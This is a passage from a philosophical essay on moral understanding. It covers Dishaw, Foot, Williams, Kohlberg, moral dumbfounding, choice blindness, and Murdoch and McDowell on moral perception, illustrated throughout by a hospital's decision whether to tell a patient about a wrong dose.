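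A third view is that each of the first two is right about some cases. It relies on Kenneth Boyd's distinction between the information someone needs to understand something and their grasp of how that information fits together. Only the information passes from speaker to hearer, but sometimes the hearer grasps how it fits together just by making sense of what he hears. If a friend in Rome says she has to leave today because she is going to a wedding in London tomorrow, anyone will understand why she has to leave. Nobody could understand the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that easily. Other explanations are easy only for people with the right background, as when a philosophy student hears why nobody can know something false.

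Moral explanations seem to range across all three. "It's her body" may be enough for a doctor who has thought about consent, while a small child would need much more. Even the doctor has to see the connection for himself, so he deserves some of the credit for understanding it. On this view, getting the reason from someone else doesn't settle whether he understands, so we have to find out what he can do with it.

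### Explaining the wrong and giving it no weight

In *The Object of Moral Understanding*, Dishaw (2024) argues that moral understanding includes understanding how a consideration bears on what to do, and that this is more important than understanding why some moral claim is true. Everyone so far has assumed that moral understanding consists only of understanding why such claims are true.

He imagines a hedge fund manager who is thinking of buying the rights to a medicine that many people desperately need and raising its price. The manager knows that this would be wrong and can explain that the people who could no longer afford the medicine could reasonably reject any principle that let someone profit from their illness in this way. He can also say whether the price rise would still be wrong in slightly different circumstances, and why, so he has all the abilities on Hills's list. But he doesn't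 see why he should justify himself to anyone, concludes that he should do whatever makes the most money, and raises the price.

Dishaw argues that the manager has a false belief about what he should do as well as a problem with motivation. This answers the natural objection that he understands and just doesn't care. Dishaw contrasts him with a second manager, who concludes that he shouldn't raise the price but does it anyway, because he can't resist the money or because a break-up has put him in a self-destructive mood. The second manager's only problem is motivation, as it was for Arpaly's Mary, who knew that she should return her friend's book.

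Both men raise the price, so we would find it hard to tell them apart by their conduct. We would have to ask each man what he thinks he ought to do and hope he answers honestly.

Dishaw's reply shows that the first manager has made a mistake, but it is less clear that the mistake is about morality. Dishaw says that what a person should do, all things considered, isn't a moral proposition. So someone could say that the manager understands morality completely and is wrong only about whether to be moral. Dishaw would answer that wrongness by its nature gives people reasons, so the manager has missed something about wrongness.

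Another objection is that the manager can't understand why the price rise is wrong if he doesn't know what wrongness is. Dishaw replies with an analogy. Zoe became an ophthalmologist because the job pays well and lets her help people. Alice can understand this without knowing that ophthalmologists are doctors, because that fact plays no part in explaining Zoe's choice. Similarly, the manager's reason not to raise the price comes from the rise being wrong, so it can't be what makes the rise wrong. Dishaw's reply seems right. Whether or not we call what the manager lacks *moral* understanding, he has missed something that the nurse sees, and Hills's six tests would not detect it.

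Dishaw's other argument concerns people who get the verdict wrong. Anna is a journalist about to leave for a dangerous region. If she tells her parents where she is going, they will lose sleep worrying, but she can't keep it from them without lying. She thinks it over carefully and decides to lie. Suppose this is a mistake, and she should tell them the truth.

Nobody can understand why Brazil won the 1986 World Cup, because Argentina won it. Similarly, Anna can't understand why lying is the right thing to do, because it isn't. She also can't understand why telling the truth is right, because she doesn't believe it is. If moral understanding is always understanding why a verdict is true, she seems to have none. Yet she noticed both considerations that mattered and was right about whether each counted for or against lying.

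Her colleague Xavier has to make the same decision. He understands why it is generally wrong to cause other people anxiety, but he gives no weight to his own parents' anxiety, perhaps because he is too excited about the trip to think of it or still resents how they hovered over him as a child. Xavier may well tell them the truth and so make the better decision, but Dishaw thinks Anna understands her situation better than he does.

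A defender of the explanatory view could say that Anna understands why lying to her parents is wrong to some extent, even though she doesn't understand why the final verdict is true. Dishaw responds by returning to Sartre's student, whom he calls Pierre. In Dishaw's version, Pierre must choose between staying with his mother and joining the underground resistance. Suppose that he should stay but decides to join, and that the only moral beliefs he forms while deciding are that he would be a bad son if he left and would act dishonourably if he stayed. Both beliefs are false, because he is being too hard on himself. Pierre then has no true moral claim that he can explain, but he still sees that his mother's grief and his compatriots' sacrifices matter.

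Dishaw admits that a later version of this example, in which Pierre forms no such beliefs, is artificial. Even if Pierre believes something simpler and true, namely that his mother's grief is a reason to stay, he needn't know *why* it is a reason. Philosophers disagree about why promises bind us, and people with no view on the question still know what to do about their promises. In another of Dishaw's examples, you are deciding whether to go jogging when you hear a removal van and remember that you promised to help a friend move. You stop thinking about jogging and start wondering what to wear for carrying furniture. You understand how the promise bears on what to do, because you treat it as important and let it direct your thinking.

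### Is it always better to grasp more reasons?

Some philosophers think that cases like the hedge fund manager's show that understanding includes feeling. Laura Callahan, for example, thinks it requires being moved by moral reasons or feeling their importance. Waggoner (2025), in *Idealization in Moral Understanding*, argues that this view has the awkward consequence that deeper understanding may make the right act harder to do. There are usually moral reasons on both sides, and someone who understands more deeply will grasp more of them, including reasons against the right act, and will also feel their pull.

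Waggoner's example is a couple, Sue and Joe. Sue's ageing mother would like to move in with them, and they ought to invite her. Joe has considered only the mother's welfare and the strain on the marriage. Sue has also considered the stress on the children, her own social life, and how a grandmother who eats meat might affect the children's vegan diet. If a friend asks about the children, Sue has an answer, whereas Joe can only repeat that it is important for Sue's mother to be with family. However, Joe may find it easier to make the phone call inviting her.

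Waggoner suggests that people who want to act well should sometimes consider only the main reasons bearing on a moral decision, much as scientists leave minor factors out of a model. Biologists studying natural selection may assume an infinite population, which lets them ignore drift (random changes in how common a trait is) even when it has had some effect. Similarly, an archer does better to think about the wind than about air pressure and solar radiation.

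The archer could, however, understand all the other factors and choose to ignore them while she shoots. Waggoner replies that moral reasons are harder to ignore, since they tend to come with feelings and may keep coming to mind. She also cites research suggesting that people who learn more pros and cons have trouble weighing them and get stuck. In other experiments she cites, regret after a choice made people less likely to repeat it. One study presented dilemmas in which people could sacrifice someone to save others. Members of the public who had felt more emotional arousal while deciding also felt more regret than trained emergency workers did.

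None of these results directly compares people with deeper and shallower moral understanding. Also, reversing a decision out of regret is a mistake only if the original decision was right. Waggoner limits her main claim to people who see that many reasons are relevant but don't know how to weigh them, and accepts that someone who can weigh them correctly will probably act better for it. This greatly weakens her own example, since she stipulates that Sue weighs everything correctly. She can still make the more modest point that a beginner on the ward may do better with two reasons he can weigh than with ten he can't.

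A short answer from the beginner is therefore ambiguous, because he may have left out the minor reasons on purpose or never noticed them. Asking "what about the children?", as the friend asked Joe, is a good way to find out.

### What would count as proof

These accounts lead to different tests of whether the junior doctor now understands. Hills would ask him for explanations and present him with new cases. Riaz would find out how much he knows about what made the silence wrong, though she wouldn't insist on a polished answer. For Sliwa, it would be enough if the doctor could reliably tell right from wrong, even if he couldn't say how. Dishaw would look at how the doctor uses the patient's claim in deciding, for example whether it leads him to rule out saying nothing.

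They also disagree about three of the people described above.

| Account | Julie, who can't explain | The manager, who sees no reason to act on his explanation | Anna, who weighs the right things and gets the verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hills | Lacks part of understanding | Understands why it is wrong | Doesn't understand why honesty is right here, though she may understand why lying counts against her plan |
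| Riaz | Can understand very well | Understands why it is wrong | Same as for Hills |
| Sliwa | Understands deeply | Knows that it is wrong, and so understands | Fails to know what is right in this case |
| Dishaw | Understands, since she responds to the right features | Lacks a central part of understanding | Understands partially |

The manager would pass any written examination in ethics. To find out what is wrong with him, an examiner would have to ask what he thinks he should do, or give him a real decision to make. The junior doctor is an easier case if all he can do is repeat his colleague's sentence. Riaz might say that the doctor understands a little, but he understands less well than the nurse on all of these accounts.

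## Which reasons show understanding, and how can we tell whether they are the real ones?

Suppose the chair of the hospital meeting goes round the table again and asks everyone why the hospital should tell the patient about the wrong dose. One man answers that the ward has green walls. The others would assume he had misheard the question or was joking, not that he had given a weak moral reason. Some answers evidently can't be moral reasons at all, and philosophers disagree about what rules them out.

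### What can count as a moral reason?

The Oxford philosopher Philippa Foot took up this question because the leading theories of her day seemed to rule nothing out. Charles Stevenson, A. J. Ayer and R. M. Hare had explained moral judgments by the attitudes or commitments they express. In *The Grammar of Goodness*, an interview with Voorhoeve (2009), Foot recalls that news of the concentration camps reached her just as she returned to Oxford in 1945, and convinced her that these theories could not be right. On such a theory, she could tell a Nazi that he was wrong, but the claim would have no substance, and there would only be a stand-off between two attitudes.

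In *Moral Arguments*, Foot (1958) argues against the idea that each person decides for himself which facts are evidence for a moral verdict. Hare had described a man who listens to everything his opponent says and then rejects the conclusion. Foot asks how he can do this, and compares him to someone who hears all the evidence that the earth is round and then asks why he should believe it. We would want to know what that person had to say about the evidence.

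Her main example is the word "rude". Calling something rude expresses disapproval, but the word applies only to behaviour that causes offence by showing a lack of respect. Someone who agrees that a remark caused this kind of offence can't deny that it was rude. If he says it is rude to walk slowly up to a front door, though this offends nobody, he doesn't really think it is rude, just as a man doesn't really think he is sitting on a pile of hay if his evidence is that it has four wooden legs and a hard back. He can refuse to discuss whether something is rude, but if he does discuss it, he can't decide for himself what counts as evidence.

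Foot thinks that moral words also have rules of evidence, and that these rules concern human good and harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) describes her example of someone who thinks he has a duty to clasp his hands three times in an hour, and praises others for doing it. Unless he can connect the clasping with some human good or harm, his view is more like a game than a moral view. The same goes for people who insist that nobody may look at hedgehogs by moonlight but admit that the rule is pointless. If they believed that looking at the hedgehogs brought disease to the village, they would have a moral reason, though a false one. The connection with good and harm is therefore a criterion of a moral reason, in the sense used earlier, because it is part of what "moral" means.

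The restriction allows more than it seems to. Foot counts Friedrich Nietzsche as a moralist even though he wanted to increase suffering, because he defended suffering by connecting it with strength and individuality. She would not count him as one if he had recommended suffering for causing absent-mindedness or lines on the face.

Foot's view could explain why the undisclosed dose matters even though the patient came to no harm. Foot asks why it matters if this sort of thing isn't done, and the nurse could answer that people can't make sensible decisions about their own treatment if they can't rely on a hospital to tell them what it did. Foot also came to describe just people as caring about truth and liberty as well as welfare, and as wanting everyone to be treated with a certain respect.

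In 1958 Foot thought everyone had reason to be just, whatever they happened to want. By 1972 she had changed her mind and held that a man who sees no reason to obey moral rules "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency". On that view, the hedge fund manager who can explain why his price rise is wrong, but sees no reason to care, need not have missed anything. Dishaw disagrees and thinks he has missed something. Foot never gave up the claim that facts about human life limit what can be a moral reason.

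D. Z. Phillips and H. O. Mounce thought that this claim settled less than Foot supposed. In *On Morality's having a Point*, they consider the suggestion that a man ought to be honest just as a plant ought to be watered, because he needs honesty to flourish. They challenge it by describing a scientific rationalist and a Catholic mother who disagree about whether she should have another child. He mentions the danger to her health and the family's income. She regards bringing children into the world as an honour, and contraception as a refusal of God's will. She may accept all his facts and still think they don't settle the question. Appealing to human good won't help, because they disagree about what counts as good.

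In the book that followed, Phillips and Mounce (1970) accept that moral conclusions can follow from facts, but only within a moral practice, so the same facts may not support the same conclusion in another practice. Beardsmore (1969) also argued against both Hare and Foot. According to Whittaker's *R. W. Beardsmore*, Beardsmore distinguished two kinds of moral disagreement. In the first, a person has been inconsistent or has forgotten something he would himself count as relevant, and an argument can put this right. In the second, people have different values, which determine what they count as a good reason, so neither can prove the other wrong by an inference that both accept. Whittaker adds that people do change their minds in such cases, but usually because an example or an experience has struck them.

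Imagine a doctor who trained in a hospital where the family hears bad news first and decides how much the patient should know. He says the hospital should tell the patient's son about the dose and let him decide whether to tell the patient. Foot would count his reason as moral because sparing someone distress is a human good, and Phillips and Mounce would count it because it belongs to a practice. Foot would expect the question of who is right to depend partly on what happens to patients who aren't told. Phillips and Mounce would warn that the doctor and the nurse may describe the same outcome differently, one as protection and the other as an insult. On either view, it would be a mistake to conclude from the doctor's unfamiliar answer that he has understood nothing.

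The practice view has its own difficulty with the hedgehog rule, because it is unclear whether the rule would become a moral one if a whole village insisted on it. A defender could reply that a moral practice must also have a place in how people bring up their children and what they feel ashamed of. But it is hard to describe that place without mentioning what the villagers think is at stake, which brings back something like Foot's requirement. I think the most defensible position is that a moral reason has to connect with something people can recognise as mattering, though practices differ a good deal in what that is.

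Even when a fact is relevant, stating it doesn't show which way it counts. Gaff (2007), in *On Reasons and Disagreement in Ethics*, argues that whether a reason counts for or against an action depends on how it weighs in someone's life. The fact that an order came from a particular person may be a reason to obey it or a reason not to. At the meeting, one person might say "she came to no harm" as a reason to leave the patient in peace. Another might say it as a reason to tell her, since the news will be easy to bear and the hospital therefore has no excuse for keeping quiet.

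### One thought too many

Sometimes a person shows understanding by not looking for a reason. Beardsmore said he would not even consider selling his children into slavery, though he knew others had done it and admitted he would struggle to justify his revulsion. Whittaker imagines him simply saying "My daughter is my child!" If he had instead compared the price with the harm to his daughter and decided against the sale, we would worry about her, even though he had reached the right verdict for a relevant reason.

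Bernard Williams gives the best-known example of this kind in *Persons, Character and Morality* (1976). A man can save only one of two people in danger, and one of them is his wife. Under some moral theories, his reason for saving her would be that it is permissible to favour one's wife in situations like this. Williams says this gives him "one thought too many". His wife might have hoped he was moved just by the thought that she was his wife.

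The man shouldn't have needed the extra thought before he could act, even though it may well be true and would be a good answer in a philosophy seminar. Kantian philosophers have replied that he doesn't need to have the thought in mind at the time, so long as he would have stopped if saving her had been wrong, for example if it had meant pushing someone else out of a lifeboat. This seems right, and it is compatible with Williams's point about what should move him. But it means we can't tell whether he has this kind of restraint from what went through his head.

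Suppose a porter in the hospital sees the patient start to fall and catches her. When asked why, he says "she was falling". If he said instead that he had considered whether preventing falls was part of his duty to patients, his reason would be sound, but his colleagues would be uneasy about him. But at the meeting the chair has asked for reasons, and a member of staff who can say only "she's a patient" has told the chair very little.

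But a person can also find something unthinkable because of prejudice. Most of the people Huckleberry Finn grew up with would have said that they just couldn't help a slave escape. So if someone feels no need for a reason, that doesn't show whether he sees the situation well or has never thought about it.

### Scoring the reasons

The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg took the opposite approach and made people state their reasons at length. From the 1950s he and his colleagues asked children and adults about moral dilemmas. In the most famous one, a woman is dying of cancer, and a druggist in her town has discovered a drug that might save her. He charges $2,000 for a small dose, ten times what it costs him. Her husband, Heinz, can raise only half. The druggist refuses to lower the price or let him pay later, and Heinz breaks in and steals the drug. The interviewer asks whether Heinz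 should have stolen it, and then keeps asking why.

Kohlberg scored people's reasoning, not their verdicts. His scheme has six stages, and at each of the early stages people can defend either verdict. At the first stage, a child might say that Heinz shouldn't steal because he will go to prison, or that he should because he will get into trouble if he lets his wife die. At the third, people talk about what a good husband would do, or about the shame Heinz would bring on his family. At the fourth, they appeal to the law and to what would happen to society if everyone broke it. At the fifth, they appeal to rights that laws exist to protect, and at the sixth, to principles that they think anyone should accept. Scorers used a manual to match what each person said to model answers for each stage.

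Kohlberg's method improved on counting verdicts because it distinguishes a child who says "he shouldn't steal it" out of fear of prison from an adult who says the same thing out of concern for the rule of law. It would also distinguish the hospital's lawyer from its nurse, but only if the lawyer said what he was really thinking.

One objection is that the method rewards people who talk well. Sliwa gives the example of Julie, who always does the right thing but can explain it only by saying that it would be unkind to do otherwise. Julie would probably score at about the third stage, while a philosophy student who treats people badly could score at the fifth. Kohlberg later acknowledged that his examples of the sixth stage had come largely from people with philosophical training or a record of moral leadership, and the final scoring manual left that stage out.

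James Rest, another American psychologist, tried to avoid this problem with the Defining Issues Test, developed in the 1970s. People read twelve considerations about each dilemma and rate how important each one is, rather than producing their own reasons. They tend to do better at recognising sophisticated reasons than at producing them, which suggests that Kohlberg's interviews missed some of what people understood. Because people can also pick out a statement just because it sounds impressive, Rest included some lofty but meaningless ones and treated high ratings for them as a warning sign.

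Kohlberg's ranking of reasons can also be disputed. In *In a Different Voice* (1982), the psychologist Carol Gilligan describes Amy, an eleven-year-old who thought that Heinz shouldn't steal the drug but that his wife shouldn't die either, and suggested that he borrow the money or talk to the druggist. Kohlberg's scheme appeared to place her a stage below a boy of the same age who argued that life is worth more than money. Gilligan thought Amy was answering a different question, about how Heinz should help his wife. Williams's example raises a similar doubt, because "She's his wife" sounds like a third-stage answer but may be exactly what a husband with good moral understanding would think.

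### People who have no reason to give

Both Kohlberg and Rest assumed that people's reasons play some part in how they reach their verdicts. In 2000 Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy described a study that put this in doubt. They interviewed 30 students at the University of Virginia about the Heinz dilemma and two stories designed to be offensive but harmless. In one, a brother and sister called Julie and Mark sleep together once. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, decide not to do it again, and keep it secret, which makes them feel closer. In the other, a woman who works in a pathology laboratory takes home a piece of a donated body due for cremation, and cooks and eats it.

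Only 20% of the students said that what Julie and Mark did was acceptable, and only 13% said so about the woman in the laboratory. The interviewer then argued against whatever reasons they gave. Students discussing Heinz could usually defend their judgments. Those discussing Julie and Mark often mentioned birth defects or emotional damage, and the interviewer reminded them that the two had used contraception and suffered no emotional damage. Many students gave up one reason after another but kept their verdict, and some said that they couldn't explain it but just knew it was wrong. The researchers called this moral dumbfounding. They concluded that the verdict had come from a quick intuition and that the students had looked for reasons afterwards.

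The study has never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, and its interpretation is open to challenge. *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* (2015), by Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman, argues that people do have reasons but the interviewer doesn't accept them. Many of their participants did not believe that the encounter was harmless, even though the story said it was. Someone who hears that two siblings slept together and were happier for it may reasonably think they were reckless, just as the hospital was careless with the dose even though the patient was lucky. Others thought that breaking a norm like this was wrong in itself. When Royzman and his colleagues set aside everyone who held either belief and questioned the remaining people about their answers, they found only one clearly dumbfounded person among 53 participants.

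This shows that the original interviews exaggerated how often people have nothing to say, but not that the reasons people accept produced their verdicts. Cillian McHugh and colleagues made this point in *Reasons or Rationalizations* (2020). Ticking a box to agree that the siblings might come to harm is easy, so the researchers also checked whether participants mentioned harm before anyone suggested it, and whether they applied the same principle to other risky activities. Few participants did all of this consistently, and dumbfounding reappeared under this stricter standard.

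Neither result shows that a dumbfounded person lacks moral understanding. Beardsmore might have been dumbfounded too if an interviewer had kept asking him what was wrong with selling a well-treated child to a kind master. But the students' confident first answers, such as the one about birth defects, are poor evidence of why they objected, since they still objected once those reasons were gone.

### Defending a view one did not hold

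Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg, of Lund University in Sweden, found a way to collect stated reasons that could not have been the real ones. For *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), they asked 160 people to rate how far they agreed with twelve moral statements in a survey on a clipboard. Some people received general principles and others received topical issues, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor email to fight crime and terrorism.

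The survey used a magic trick. When participants turned over the first page, a strip carrying some of the statements stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing reversed versions underneath. Someone who had strongly agreed that the state should be forbidden to monitor email now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted to. The experimenter then asked participants to read out some of their answers, including two that had been reversed, and explain them.

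Most of the reversals went unnoticed, and 69% of the participants accepted at least one of the two. On at least one statement, 53% argued clearly for the opposite of what they had originally marked. The researchers call this failure to notice "choice blindness". A woman who had opposed monitoring a few minutes earlier might defend it by saying that it keeps people safe, which was not why she had opposed it.

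She may not have invented her explanation. Most people can see something on both sides of a question like this, so she may sincerely believe what she said about safety. She may also have felt awkward about contradicting her own form, although the experimenters asked people afterwards whether they had noticed anything odd. And she may have had a reason for her first answer. But the survey does show that a fluent, sincere explanation can sound the same whether or not it describes how the speaker reached the verdict. If the chair asks the lawyer for his reason and he gives the nurse's, she can't tell from listening whether it is his operative reason, and he may not know himself.

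### Testing the reason for telling the patient

Suppose the nurse and the lawyer both say that the hospital should tell the patient because she is entitled to know what it did to her. The chair can't observe what led either of them to say so, but she can alter the case and see whether their verdicts change.

She could start by removing the stated reason. She could ask the lawyer to imagine that, before treatment, the patient signed a statement saying she did not want to hear about mistakes that did her no harm. If the patient's entitlement to know was what mattered to him, he should now hesitate, or at least explain why the statement doesn't release the hospital. If he says "tell her" exactly as before, her entitlement can't have been the only thing supporting his verdict.

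The signed statement may also make a lawsuit less likely, so the lawyer might change his verdict for his own reason and appear to pass the test. To prevent this, the chair has to add that a court would ignore the statement, so that only the patient's wishes have changed. Even then, the test can't rule out a second reason. If the nurse also believes that telling patients keeps the staff careful, she would still say "tell her", even though the patient's entitlement did move her in the original case.

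The reverse test keeps the stated reason and changes something that shouldn't matter. The chair might say that the time limit for suing has passed, or that the patient's treatment was free. The patient is still just as entitled to the truth. If the lawyer now sees no need to tell her, the risk of a lawsuit was at least part of the lawyer's reason for telling her. Saying that the treatment was free would expose the manager who thinks that the hospital owes honesty only to paying patients.

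An unchanged verdict rules out only the influences the chair thought of varying. It may not even rule out those, because anyone who hears both versions together can see what she is testing. She could avoid this by giving each version to different people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 45 out of 50 staff would tell a paying patient and 30 out of another 50 would tell one who hadn't paid. If the two groups are otherwise alike, payment changes the decision of at least three in ten staff. But the chair still won't know which ones, and they may all sincerely say that money didn't influence them.

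People can also disagree about what is irrelevant. The lawyer could say that a hospital ought to consider legal risk because a large payout would leave less money for other patients. That is a moral reason by Foot's standard, but he didn't give it, so we have still learned something about him from the test.

Both of these tests use imaginary cases, and the lawyer can answer those by working out what the patient's entitlement implies, whether or not he cares about it. Not caring is harder to hide when acting on the reason goes against one's own interests. Suppose that the nurse drew up the wrong dose, nobody else knows, and telling the patient will put the mistake on her own record. If the nurse tells the patient anyway, we can rule out that she favours honesty only when somebody else bears the consequences.

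If the nurse admits her mistake, we can't rule out every self-interested motive. She may be afraid that it will come out later and look worse, or want to be known as someone who admits mistakes. A willingness to make sacrifices also doesn't show that someone's reason is good. Ron, who refrains from killing Tamara only because she is Jewish, might give up a great deal for his principle. And if the nurse keeps quiet, she may still know that she should speak up, just as Arpaly's Mary knew that she should return the book but stayed at home.

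Finally, the chair could compare what people say to different audiences. The lawyer says at the meeting that the patient is entitled to the truth. If he has written to the hospital's insurers that disclosure is worthwhile only because she is likely to find out, the reason he gave at the meeting seems not to be his real one. A note he wrote before he knew anyone would ask for his reasons would be even better evidence of what they are.

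However, people have good grounds for giving different reasons to different listeners. An insurer needs to know about the legal risk and the patient doesn't, and the reasons given to each may be true and sincere. Tara does this without noticing when she cites the oracle to her religious neighbours. We learn most from the comparison when the reasons conflict, or when the verdict changes with the audience. We learn very little from it about someone who is mistaken about his own reasons. The participants in the Lund survey would presumably have told their friends the same thing they told the experimenter, and only a changed case could have shown that their explanation had nothing to do with their original answer.

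A person can fail these tests because they misunderstand the situation or because they acted for the wrong reason. If the manager's verdict depends on who paid, and he can't see that payment is irrelevant, he has misunderstood why the patient should know. The lawyer may be able to say correctly what the patient's entitlement requires in every version of the case, and still have spoken up only because of the lawsuit. He may then understand the situation as well as the nurse does and lack only the credit for speaking up.

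## What shows that someone sees a situation as we do?

Before the hospital meeting, somebody must have read the patient's chart and seen that a wrong number in it mattered morally. Philosophers call this moral perception, which is noticing the morally important features of a situation and describing it in terms that bring them out. The British novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch thought most moral work happens at this stage, because the way people have been looking at a situation has usually decided their choice by the time they make it.

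### The mother-in-law

Murdoch's best-known example, from *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), is about a woman, M, who thinks her son has married beneath him. She finds her daughter-in-law, D, good-hearted but unpolished, noisy and childish. M is too well-mannered to let this show and always treats D beautifully. Murdoch suggests that D might have emigrated or died, to rule out any difference in behaviour.

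M then reflects that she is old-fashioned and certainly jealous, and decides to look again. Philosophy Break's *Iris Murdoch on the Morality of Attention, and the Hostile Mother-in-Law* quotes the passage in which she discovers that D is "not vulgar but refreshingly simple". Murdoch calls what M is doing "attention", a word she took from the French philosopher Simone Weil. Some philosophers of Murdoch's time thought moral activity consisted of choices and outward acts. On their view M has done nothing, which Murdoch thought plainly false.

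Murdoch's example is awkward for anyone who wants to judge M from the outside, because M's understanding can improve before anyone has a chance to find out. Her son would have seen the same gracious woman before and after. But if D were alive and nearby, she might ask M for a loan, or a friend might invite M to gossip about D, and M might now respond differently. Murdoch removes these occasions from the story, but that doesn't show that M would have behaved the same way if they had arisen.

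M might also be fooling herself. A mother who wants a quiet life could easily talk herself into calling rudeness "spontaneous". Murdoch admits that some people would describe M this way, but says she is imagining a case where love or justice moves M. A kinder view of someone isn't always more accurate, and if D were cruel to her husband, M ought to see that too. The best reason to trust M's second view is that she can say how her own jealousy distorted the first.

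### What a kind person sees

In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) develops a similar idea into an account of virtue, starting with kindness. A kind person reliably acts kindly when the situation requires it, and unlike a lioness defending her cubs, she isn't acting on blind instinct. Her reason for acting is that the situation requires it, so she must be aware of this each time. McDowell concludes that she has a reliable sensitivity to what situations require, which he calls a sort of perceptual capacity. She doesn't need to think of her acts as kind, as long as each strikes her as the thing to do, which is roughly what Sliwa's Julie says when asked to explain herself.

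This sensitivity has to cover more than people's feelings. Sometimes an act will upset one person, but the important fact is that somebody else has a right to it. A person who always gave way to whoever was upset would often act wrongly, so a kind person must also recognise when fairness matters more.

Two people can know the same facts and still see a situation differently, because different facts stand out to them. Suppose a man is about to leave for a party when he learns that a friend is in trouble and would welcome some company. If he is a good friend, the trouble stands out to him. McDowell thinks that for a virtuous person in this position, the party is "silenced", meaning that it stops counting as a reason at all rather than being outweighed. Someone who feels torn but goes to his friend anyway does the right thing without seeing the situation quite as the virtuous person does.

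McDowell thinks that what a kind person knows can't be written down as a set of rules, and neither can any other reasonably adult moral outlook. However carefully someone wrote the rules, she would meet cases where applying them mechanically seemed wrong to her. For example, "Tell patients about errors" needs an exception for a patient who has asked not to hear about them, and that exception needs another for errors that affect her next treatment, and so on.

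### Following a rule

A sceptic may object that if there is no rule, the kind person has nothing to get right. On this view, she just reacts to one case after another, and we give her too much credit by calling this perception. McDowell replies with another of Wittgenstein's examples about numbers.

A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and continues correctly up to 1000. Then he writes 1004 and 1008, and insists that he is going on in the same way. Nothing he did before 1000 ruled this out. If he had said "I'm adding 2 each time", we still wouldn't have known what he took those words to require.

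When a pupil seems to understand how to continue a number series, we are confident that he will go on correctly, and McDowell thinks we are right to be. He argues that our confidence rests on the fact that people share a sense of what is similar to what, along with much else that Wittgenstein called a "form of life". We tend to imagine that the pupil also has something like a machine in his mind, which works by the rule and produces the right numbers. McDowell argues that this adds nothing to our confidence, because our only evidence for the machine is a finite stretch of correct answers, and a machine that went wrong after 1000 would have produced the same ones.

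So even in arithmetic, where there is a rule, applying it depends on shared responses that the rule can't supply. If "1002" is still the correct answer despite this, then the lack of a rule for kindness doesn't show that the kind person has nothing to be correct about. She may still be right when she has run out of arguments and can only say "but don't you see?"

This is a good answer to the sceptic, but it doesn't show that moral perception has no rules behind it. The number series does have a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the counterexample that a speaker can just "see" that a sentence is ungrammatical, although grammar is governed by rules. Most English speakers can hear that something is wrong with "a red big bus" but couldn't state the rule about the order of adjectives. A kind person's perception might work the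 same way. The entry also points out that if McDowell's argument works, it seems to work for every concept, which would leave a moral principle no worse off than the rule for adding 2.

Other philosophers have argued that there must be unstated rules. Tsu (2020) explains in *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?* that Barbara Herman thinks we notice that an act is a lie or a chance to help because we have learned "rules of moral salience", which tell us what to look out for. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that nobody could learn from a limited number of examples to apply "wrong" to endless new cases unless those cases had some pattern in common. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge add that a wise person could hardly be reliable if the features that might matter were too many to track.

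Tsu replies that almost anything can matter in the right setting. The colour of a man's shoelaces matters if he has promised his girlfriend to wear the yellow ones. This example isn't very convincing, since a rule about promises would be enough to direct his attention to his shoes. Tsu's exceptions to that rule are more convincing. A promise normally gives someone a reason to keep it, but not if they were forced to make it, unless they were forced in order to stop them from harming innocent people. It also gives them no reason if the other person has asked them not to keep it. A list of rules long enough to be correct may be too long for anyone to remember. People may learn moral words from typical cases and judge new ones by resemblance, even if the cases have no feature in common.

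These replies make unstated rules look less likely but can't exclude them, because a complicated enough rule will fit any finite set of judgments. We don't have to settle this to judge whether the nurse understands. Whether she follows unstated rules or none at all, she can't recite any, so we have to see what she picks out in a situation that is new to her.

The nurse may well need some moral knowledge before she can notice anything morally relevant. Some philosophers conclude that what looks like moral perception is applying principles learned in some other way. *Moral Perception without (Prior) Moral Knowledge* (2018) answers that the background knowledge could also have come from perception. The nurse may have learned what to look for from the first few times she saw information withheld from patients.

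### Signs that someone has noticed

Suppose the nurse was checking the chart for the patient's next appointment when she saw the wrong dose, and went to find out whether anyone had told the patient. This is better evidence of understanding than anything she says at the meeting. Everybody at the meeting knew from the chair's question that there was something to decide and roughly what it was about, whereas the nurse had to pick out the dose from dozens of other facts on the chart. But noticing counts for less in someone who raises the alarm about everything, including minor problems such as a late lunch. He would have reported the wrong dose too, and that would show little about how he understands it.

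Her choice of words is another sign. One member of staff may report "a medication event with no adverse outcome", and another "we gave her the wrong drug dose and sent her home thinking everything had gone well". Both descriptions are true, but only the second includes the patient's false belief about her own treatment, which is what makes silence wrong. Someone who read only the first would find it hard to see why anyone would call a meeting. M's progress with D was also largely a matter of finding better words for her. But people pick up vocabulary from those around them, so the right words are stronger evidence when speakers have had to find them for themselves.

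The right questions are harder to pick up, because the missing fact varies from case to case. If the junior doctor asks whether the patient ever said she didn't want to hear about such things, he evidently thinks her wishes could change the answer. The lawyer might ask when the time limit for suing runs out. Each shows what his verdict depends on before anyone tests him. Someone can also ask a question to put off a decision, so it matters whether he uses the answer.

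Hesitation is evidence of understanding only when there is something to hesitate about. Suppose a patient received the wrong dose because the ward confused her with the woman in the next bed, and nobody can explain the mistake without revealing that woman's diagnosis. Someone who immediately says "tell her" has probably not noticed the risk to the other woman's privacy. But if the question were whether to falsify the chart, a long pause would be worrying, for the same reason that Bernard Williams thought a husband has "one thought too many" if he considers whether it is permissible to save his wife rather than a stranger. Observers may also misread a pause.

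### Regret after the right choice

Suppose the staff decide that the first patient must know, and that they can't avoid revealing the other woman's diagnosis. Williams's view in *Ethical Consistency* (1965) implies that they may have something to regret even if they are right. He compares conflicts between obligations with conflicts between beliefs. When I discover that two of my beliefs can't both be true, I give one up and have no reason to regret losing it. But deciding which of two conflicting obligations to meet doesn't show that the other was never real. The woman in the next bed still had a claim to privacy, and the hospital has failed to respect it.

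Her nurse might therefore tell her what the hospital disclosed and apologize, while still believing the disclosure was right. This is a sign of understanding because it shows that the nurse still recognizes the patient's claim, even though it was outweighed. A colleague who says "we did the right thing, so she has nothing to complain about" treats the decision as if it abolished her claim.

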